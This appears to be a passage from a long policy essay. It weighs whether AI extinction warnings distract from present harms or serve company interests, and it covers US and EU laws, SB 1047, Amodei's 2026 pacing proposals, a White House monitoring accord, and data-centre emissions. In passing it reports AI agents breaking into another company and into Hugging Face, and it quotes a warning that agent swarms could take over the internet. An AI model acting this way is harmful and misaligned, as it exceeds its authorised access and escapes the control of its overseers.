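Laws are a harder test than hearings because politicians have to agree on a text. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced ("frontier") models and to report critical safety incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the first US state law directed at such developers. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

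According to Migineishvili and colleagues, states had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. If SB 53 was the first to target frontier developers, all of those earlier laws were about something else. Some only set up a committee and don't protect anyone, but together the laws suggest that legislators were not concerned only with extinction.

Lawmakers kept passing laws on present harms after they began regulating frontier AI models. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's frontier AI law, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to adopt a procedure for users who talk about suicide. That spring, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, by 409 votes to 2 in the House, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress passed nothing comparable on frontier models that year.

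A critic could reply that these were the easy cases. Hardly anyone in politics will defend fake nude pictures of schoolgirls or a chatbot that discusses suicide methods with a child. Rules against biased hiring software, however, impose costs on thousands of ordinary businesses, which lobby against them. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024, but legislators postponed it by five months in August 2025 after companies complained. Present harms that affect children seem to get laws quickly, while those that affect job applicants or benefit claimants wait. Lobbying, rather than fear of extinction, explains that difference.

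The biggest reversal in American policy also had little to do with extinction. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began to dismantle Biden's AI policies, including his executive order, calling them barriers to innovation. It then proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress refused, but the plan would have threatened laws on both frontier models and discrimination, which put the administration at odds with people who fear extinction as well as people who campaign against present harms.

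### Why Europe delayed its rules

The European Union is the most suspicious case. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for benefits, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. So the rules wanted by people worried about catastrophe were in force while the main protections against discrimination were still at least a year away.

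The Act's original timetable explains much of the order of these events, since it always gave high-risk systems an extra year. People justified the further delay on business grounds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that heavy regulation was holding back European technology firms. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. They also wanted to pause the rules on general-purpose models, a step that someone who feared extinction would have had no reason to support.

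From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Europe's legislators thus used one law to postpone protection from some present harms and add protection from others. This looks much more like the American pattern than like the work of people preoccupied with superintelligence. In that pattern, a rule that costs many employers money is delayed, while a rule against something almost everyone finds disgusting passes.

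Concern about catastrophe could still have contributed by taking up officials' time. The Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, spent much of its first year on a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission later missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. If the same officials were responsible for both, the work on powerful models may have slowed the work on ordinary ones. Late standards were a separate problem, because independent standards bodies write them. Competitiveness is a well-documented cause, but without records of who worked on what, distraction is only a possible one.

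### What would settle the question

Most of this evidence compares different people at different times. A proper test would follow the same newsrooms, committees and funders for several years and record what each did before and after a surge of extinction warnings. Coxon's resignation is a useful starting point because its date was unrelated to any news about welfare software or data workers.

Even with such records, researchers would have to choose what to count. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI in the month before the resignation, including 30 on present harms, and 160 in the month after, including 36 on present harms. A critic could call this distraction because the share on present harms fell from 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent. Someone worried about extinction could call it proof that attention grows, since the number of articles on present harms rose by six. Neither would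 know how many articles the newspaper would have run if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

A comparison with other newspapers would help. If similar papers that largely ignored Coxon went from 30 articles on present harms to 45 in the same month, the extinction story probably led the first paper to publish about nine fewer such articles than it otherwise would have. If they stayed at 30, the story probably led it to publish six more. A good comparison would need many newspapers and would have to allow for other events, such as a new model or a lawsuit, that affected some papers more than others.

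The most useful records from funders would be the applications they turned down. A foundation's published grants show that it paid for research on runaway AI, but only its files would show whether a project on discrimination was next in line for the money. Legislative committees are easier to study because their hearings are public. A researcher could time how many minutes of Leach's 15 hours went to each kind of harm, then do the same for later hearings. Regulators could publish how many staff-days they spend on frontier models and how many on hiring, credit and benefits. If time on hiring, credit and benefits fell whenever time on frontier models rose, and no industry lobbying or budget cut explained it, critics would have the evidence they have lacked since 2023 that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms.

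## Whose interests do extinction warnings serve?

Even if extinction warnings don't distract anyone from present harms, they may still bring money or power to the companies that issue them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had accused his company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for talking about AI's risks. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it so that they serve its own interests. The following month, the blogger Scott Alexander called such accusations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

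Critics make four different charges, and each needs its own evidence.

| Charge | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | Customers who buy more from companies that warn |
| Warnings attract investment | Investors who would have stayed away without the warnings |
| Warnings make companies the indispensable advisers on their own regulation | Officials who turn to the companies because they think nobody else understands the danger |
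| Warnings favour rules that burden smaller rivals | Large companies that back such rules, and costs that fall mainly on newcomers |

Any of these charges could be true without anyone lying, because a company can profit from a fear its leaders honestly hold.

### Does fear sell AI?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as bad news. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta, which tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray is repeating that sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to AI doom. Trent (2026) makes the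 point more bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calling "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department.

Vinsel mostly criticized academics and journalists. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he argued in 2024 that progressive scholars who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Critics of AI's present harms can also engage in criti-hype.

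A warning can bring a company attention. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers around the world described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the episode can't show that fear brings in customers.

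A firm buying payroll software has no obvious reason to choose a supplier who says its products may one day escape human control. Nvidia gains from almost any increase in spending on AI. If talk of extinction increased that spending, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have good reason to encourage it, but he ridicules it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a second essay, in which he called for a legal speed limit on self-improving AI and announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) linked the fall to a passage in which Amodei said Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and Claude had sped up the work. If the essay advertised anything to investors, it was probably Claude's usefulness in writing office software.

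The charge about investment is stronger for Anthropic's early years. Jaan Tallinn invested because he cared about safety, and in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put in about $500 million. Fear of AI did bring in capital then, but it explains much less of the company's later growth. In September 2026, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported that Anthropic was preparing a share listing that would value it at more than $2 trillion, and investors don't value a company that highly because of its warnings.

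### AGI as the end of argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a broader case in its 2025 paper *The AGI Mythology*, which calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". In its view, AGI is so abstract and absolute a goal that it takes priority over every other one. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed AI's effects on the climate on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Unlike people who promoted earlier technical fixes, AGI's promoters don't have to explain how it would work. They also say that somebody will build it whatever happens, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already use.

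AI Now argues that extinction warnings have much the same effect, making flawed systems look all-powerful and feeding the idea of an arms race that the United States must win against China. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it, and says the warnings encourage adoption and strengthen AI companies.

AI Now's argument about AGI's promise is convincing, since companies openly use that promise to raise money. Its argument about warnings has much less support. AI Now writes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, but the only source it cites for this is an article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears. AI Now offers no evidence that anyone adopted AI because of a warning. It also doesn't claim that anyone planned these effects, so the denial of a plot in Alexander's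 title doesn't rebut its argument.

Emily Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as experts is relevant to the charge about advisers. Prospect adds that boosters and doomers both proclaim AI's "awesome power". If only the builders understand that power, officials will naturally ask them how to regulate it. Bender argues that countering the companies' power takes "many different kinds of expertise". An essay in *Noema*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, similarly claims that talk of superintelligence spreads because "a well-resourced movement" has given it money and access to power.

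AI companies do have access to lawmakers, but the industry's witnesses at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 talked mainly about AI's benefits. They would probably have filled most of the seats even if no company leader had ever mentioned extinction.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that seven overlapping movements, not just the companies, drive the race to AGI. They call the movements TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and extropians were an early, very optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect the singularity, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community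 that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. This has some support, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also argue that people in these movements use the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction to justify expensive and harmful projects. On this view, accelerationists, who want AGI quickly, and doomers, who fear it, are closely related. Both think AGI will decide humanity's future, and many doomers conclude that careful people should build it first.

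That is a fairly accurate account of how OpenAI and Anthropic began. Unlike a theory of cynical marketing, it can also explain why people who sincerely fear a technology would spend their careers building it.

Critics of the thesis object to grouping seven movements together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, said Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a monolith and Torres takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the thesis highly polemical and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a think tank that favours human enhancement, called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines beliefs nobody could hold at once. Many effective altruists give money to malaria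 charities and do not want to engineer superhumans.

The ancestry is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a committed eugenicist, but that does not make correlations unreliable. Whether people can control a superintelligence does not depend on what Huxley believed. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not rely on history, and someone who fears extinction could fully agree with it. Engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for, and since AGI is supposed to do everything, nobody can specify the tests it must pass.

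### The case against a plot

Industries usually play down the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. Exxon is an even better comparison because its own scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s while the company publicly cast doubt on it. If AI companies behaved like Exxon, they would fund studies to show that superintelligence is harmless.

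Alexander adds that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

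In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race, and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei's proposals in 2026 look much like Hedley's. The story also shows that people at the same company can have quite different motives, so OpenAI may not have a single motive.

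People without AI products to sell also warn of extinction. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics, according to Alexander, and 72 per cent of them wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years, so Alexander overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton has since left Google, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both men and now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

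Some employees have also given up money, or risked losing it, in order to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $2 million. He didn't know that OpenAI would later drop the threat to his shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested.

This evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the danger, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that they benefit from it. Someone who worried about AI in 2013 can find in 2026 that the worry is good for business, and may be slow to notice when it leads him to a convenient conclusion.

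Companies sometimes support regulation of their own industry. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the market leader. In September 2026 Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Philip Morris case is a good answer, because the company supported regulation that it did not expect to bankrupt it. The New Indian Express, in its reply to Trump, cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

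### The fight over SB 1047

One test of the charge about smaller rivals was SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that California's legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to outside audits and be able to shut down any copy of the model they controlled. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

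The bill would have exempted a start-up that spent $99 million on training a new model, while the biggest companies would have had to comply. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although they should have supported it if such laws protect big companies. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, the state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered support only if legislators weakened the bill, for example by removing the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made several of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

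Investors in small companies also opposed it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The exemption didn't reassure them, because many start-ups build on models that Meta and others release for anyone to download. If the law made Meta liable for what strangers did with its models, Meta might stop releasing them. This is the most plausible way a law on catastrophic risk could hurt small companies it doesn't cover.

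A defender of the capture charge could say that companies want only the kind of regulation that suits them. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful models. A licence keeps competitors out, whereas a law like SB 1047, which lets the state sue, makes the licence-holder pay for its mistakes. A company that cared only about its profits would ask for licences and oppose such a law, and OpenAI did both. The fight over SB 1047 therefore refutes the claim that AI companies welcome any law about catastrophe, but it reflects badly on OpenAI, which had warned of extinction and then opposed a fairly mild law against much smaller disasters.

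More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Those who still worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta publicly contradicted their employers, which is hard to explain as marketing.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

An event helps distinguish sincere concern from self-interest only if one motive makes it more likely than the other does. By that standard, many of the dramatic events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence for either motive.

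In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him. He wrote that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China.

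In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also argues that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. If that is true, self-interest would give a leader as much reason to propose a slowdown as fear would.

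The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* takes its title from the word for competitors who agree to limit what they produce. The agreement Amodei wants would need an exemption from competition law. Cartels normally restrict output to raise prices, whereas these companies would limit how fast they improve their models. Customers might still end up paying more for older products.

The other company leaders replied quickly. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's reply committed him to nothing, and a company that is behind has an obvious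 reason to want the companies ahead of it to slow down.

Amodei's essay links its central phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. Employees risk very little by signing a letter that their chief executive publicly agrees with, and those who own shares might gain if a slowdown preserved their company's lead. The 2024 letter on SB 1047 is better evidence of sincerity, since many of its signatories had something to lose.

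Amodei's second essay is more revealing because it contains proposals that an incumbent would not normally make. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. Big companies usually ask for one national rule and protection from lawsuits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law he proposes would apply only to the leading companies and would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

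This weakens the American Conservative's claim that his proposals would stifle newcomers, though a newcomer would face the full cost as soon as it caught up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, still thinks such rules let incumbents shut out later entrants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

However, a proposal commits a company to little until it becomes law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want to pass an AI bill. A company that expects regulation has a good reason to publish its own draft before lawmakers write theirs.

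### The pauses and the accord

Anthropic's delay seems a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than a hundred others to follow. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it.

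Such a delay is more likely from a sincerely concerned company than from a self-interested one, but outsiders can't easily check how much the company lost by it. Big projects often run late anyway, and a company can use idle computers to serve customers. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He asks Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. The gap is consistent with a fear of losing to rivals who don't wait, but also with a wish for every company to bear the same burden.

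The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow their development after September but kept releasing new frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, the same month it listed its shares on the Nasdaq. OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful even if nobody there feared extinction, because its agents had broken into another company. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, despite Hassabis's support for pacing.

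Anthropic's strategy makes its motives especially hard to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices attract staff and customers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He adds that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. He may well be right, but on this theory almost anything that makes Anthropic richer also serves safety, including new models and a share listing. If he can describe every profitable decision as good for safety, nobody can test his sincerity by looking for conflicts between the two. Decisions that clearly lose the company money are a better test, and Amodei says there have been many.

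The White House accord of 29 September is the least informative evidence about whose interests the warnings serve. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists the four layers of control each company promised: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It says only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

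A signature on such a document can't be evidence of concern, because sceptics are equally willing to sign. A worried company would sign, and so would one that wanted to avoid a stricter law. Trump signed about two weeks after calling the fear of AI a "hoax", and Nvidia signed although Huang dismisses the extinction estimates.

The accord does support the charge about advisers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet to set the standards themselves. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, which gives AI Now a strong example of a government adopting the industry's grandest description of its own product.

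### Why motive still matters

Who benefits from extinction warnings does not settle whether AI is dangerous. A company that sells fire alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Among the sceptics, Huang sells chips and LeCun runs an AI company, but neither fact shows that their arguments are wrong. Tests that outsiders can repeat are better evidence of whether a system can escape its makers' control.

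A speaker's motive matters more when outsiders can't check the claim. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave the public something to examine, but when an Anthropic employee puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, the public has only his word and judgement. People can reasonably trust him less if his employer gains from the estimate, and more if he loses by giving it.

Whose interests the warnings serve matters most when deciding who should write the rules, because even sincere people tend to favour rules that suit them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. His best example is the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.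 He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If the company pays them well, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will soon apply for jobs there. He thinks the evaluators would resemble bank supervisors less than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, nearly four times what Enron paid Andersen in 2000. The magazine also points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. A public authority would hardly choose an inspector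 with such ties if it had another, though the ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

Karpf also wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was not quite fair even in September, when Amodei called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. It is less fair now that Amodei has written, in his second essay, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He and Karpf now agree that the rules need legal force, and they disagree mainly about how much influence the companies should have over them.

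AI companies have to be involved in regulation because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but they can share that information without drafting the law. It also matters little whether they fund the inspectors, as long as they can't choose or dismiss them. American banks, for example, pay fees that fund one of their main federal regulators, but a bank can't fire an examiner who finds a problem. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the commission could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Doing so wouldn't require the companies' advice about superintelligence.

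A regulator would also need enough expertise to know when a company is withholding information. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction and supports much of Amodei's plan, says that AI companies have not given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

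## What does the race to build advanced AI do to the climate?

AI companies are building data centres faster than many power grids can connect them. Some critics conclude that climate change should rank above runaway AI as a threat, because runaway AI may never exist, while the race to build it is already raising emissions. The companies reply that AI will help to solve climate change. On the best available figures, the world's data centres will cause about 1 per cent of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, and AI will account for a little under half of that. These emissions matter, but they are much too small to make the race a climate catastrophe by itself. If governments come to rely on the promise that AI will help to solve climate change, that promise could do more harm than the data centres.

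### The case for reversing the ranking

Hattiangadi and colleagues make the fullest case that the race is the greater danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has good reason to expect AGI soon, so the chance that AI will destroy humanity is tiny.
2. Companies are racing to build it anyway, and by 2030 AI will use 3 per cent of the energy the world consumes.
3. Low-carbon power is arriving too slowly, so fossil fuels will meet most of this new demand.
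4. The world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe, and the race could hasten an irreversible tipping point.
5. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, people are unlikely to build it in time.

In an interview for the AI Now Institute, the writer Naomi Klein called the AI "arms race" incompatible with climate goals. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.

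The first step is too strong, since people who don't know how to build AGI can't be sure it is a long way off. The other steps are about energy and are much easier to check.

### Where the 3 per cent comes from

The figure of 3 per cent is a misreading of *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), a United Nations University report. There it is a share of the world's electricity, not of all its energy, and it covers every data centre, including those that stream films and store office files. Aczel and colleagues put AI's share of data centres' electricity at about 20 per cent in 2025 and 40 per cent in 2030. The mistake is easy to make because the press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), attributes the whole amount to "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence".

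The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives very similar totals. In the agency's report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, and project about 950 TWh in 2030. They expect data centres that specialise in AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That is somewhat more than the 378 TWh that Aczel and colleagues project for AI, perhaps because the IEA counts whole buildings.

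The share depends on what we count and what we compare it with:

| Electricity use in 2030 | Amount | Share of world electricity | Share of world final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 945 to 950 TWh | 3% | 0.8% |
| AI only | 378 to 465 TWh | 1.2 to 1.5% | 0.3 to 0.4% |

Final energy is the energy that reaches users, including petrol and heating gas as well as electricity. So the correct figure for AI is roughly a tenth of the essay's figure.

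Kolasi and Damiani (2026) give a much higher estimate in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, attributing 1.1 per cent of global energy demand and 1.2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to AI. Their emissions figure is more than three times what Aczel and colleagues attribute to all data centres in 2025. Kolasi and Damiani published their estimate in a newsletter and say it is over five times earlier ones, so other researchers should check it before anyone relies on it.

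### Which fuels meet the new demand

The claim that fossil fuels meet most of data centres' additional demand holds for the United States and China, by far the largest markets, but not worldwide. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projected that renewables would meet nearly half of the additional demand worldwide up to 2030, and coal and gas a little over 40 per cent. In the United States, it projected that gas would supply over 130 TWh more a year by 2030 and renewables 110 TWh more.

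Even the global split may understate how much fossil fuel is burned because of data centres, since the IEA generally assigns each one the mix of power on its local grid. If a new wind farm would have allowed a coal plant to close, but a new data centre uses as much power as the wind farm produces, the coal plant stays open. The data centre may still be counted as using wind power. Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades, raises this problem in *A human environmentalism* when he complains that data centres take electricity just when the world needs all its clean power to replace fossil fuels.

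However, technology companies signed about 40 per cent of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh, and some of the wind and solar farms behind those contracts would not exist without them. Companies have also announced plans to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, though the first won't start up until around 2030.

### One per cent of emissions

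A power grid with roughly average emissions produces about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 950 TWh would produce 380 million tonnes, about 1 per cent of the world's 38 billion tonnes of energy-related emissions. AI would account for 150 to 190 million tonnes of that. Published projections for 2030 are close to the 380 million total. The IEA gave 320 million tonnes for all data centres, and Aczel and colleagues give 399 million, including other greenhouse gases. Both figures are less than half of what aircraft already emit.

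The outlook beyond 2030 has worsened, however. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres' emissions to fall to about 300 million tonnes by 2035. A year later, its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected about 350 million tonnes for 2035.

The Jakarta Post's *Glimpses of hope from the UN General Assembly* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from the research company BloombergNEF, that AI will raise the power sector's emissions by 10 per cent over the next decade. Power stations emit around 14 billion tonnes a year, so this would mean an extra 1.4 billion tonnes a year. This estimate and the IEA's projection can't both be right unless they cover very different things, such as coal plants that stay open because of data centres.

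Five years of the whole world's carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming. If data centres produce 1 per cent of those emissions, their share of the warming would be about 0.001°C. Such a small addition could in principle cross a tipping point, but so could the same amount of carbon dioxide from any other industry. The 18 per cent cut that Hattiangadi and colleagues call for amounts to about 10 billion tonnes a year, and growth in data centres between 2025 and 2030 adds about 2 per cent to that amount.

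R. Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 if emissions stayed high. At that rate, ten years of emissions at 380 million tonnes a year, about one per cent of the global total, would cause about 860,000 deaths. A 1 in 9,000 chance of human extinction carries about the same number of expected deaths, so by this measure the race's emissions are the greater danger only if the chance of extinction is lower than that. Hattiangadi and colleagues do call it minuscule, but their ranking then depends almost entirely on the first step of their argument rather than on the energy figures.

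Much of AI's electricity use has little to do with the race for AGI. Aczel and colleagues estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of it goes on answering users' requests and the rest on training models. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably emitted about 25,000 tonnes, less than 0.01 per cent of what data centres may emit in 2030. If every company gave up on AGI, people would still want chatbots and AI video. But investors pay for so much capacity partly because they hope for AGI, so counting only training would understate the race's effect.

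If investors came to share the critics' doubts about AGI, the build-out would probably slow. In an IEA scenario where people adopt AI more slowly and companies struggle to make money from it, data centres need over 40 per cent less electricity in 2035 than in the agency's main projection. In its faster-adoption scenario, they need 45 per cent more. Emissions would therefore be highest if AI achieved the kind of commercial success that sceptics tend to doubt.

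### Large for Texas, small for the world

Data centres cluster, so electricity use that is modest globally can strain one region. In Ireland they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024. The IEA projects that they will account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. By then, according to the agency's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, the American economy will use more electricity to process data than to make all energy-intensive goods combined, including aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals. The largest data centre under construction in 2025 was due to use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to slides from the IEA (2025).

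Texas shows how difficult it has become to plan for this. In December 2024, large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, were asking the state's grid operator to connect 63 gigawatts. By January 2026 the queue had grown to over 230 gigawatts, though Texas has never used more than 85 at one time. Spencer and Singh warn that developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of this. But a utility risks blackouts if it plans for too little demand, and may build unneeded gas plants if it plans for too much.

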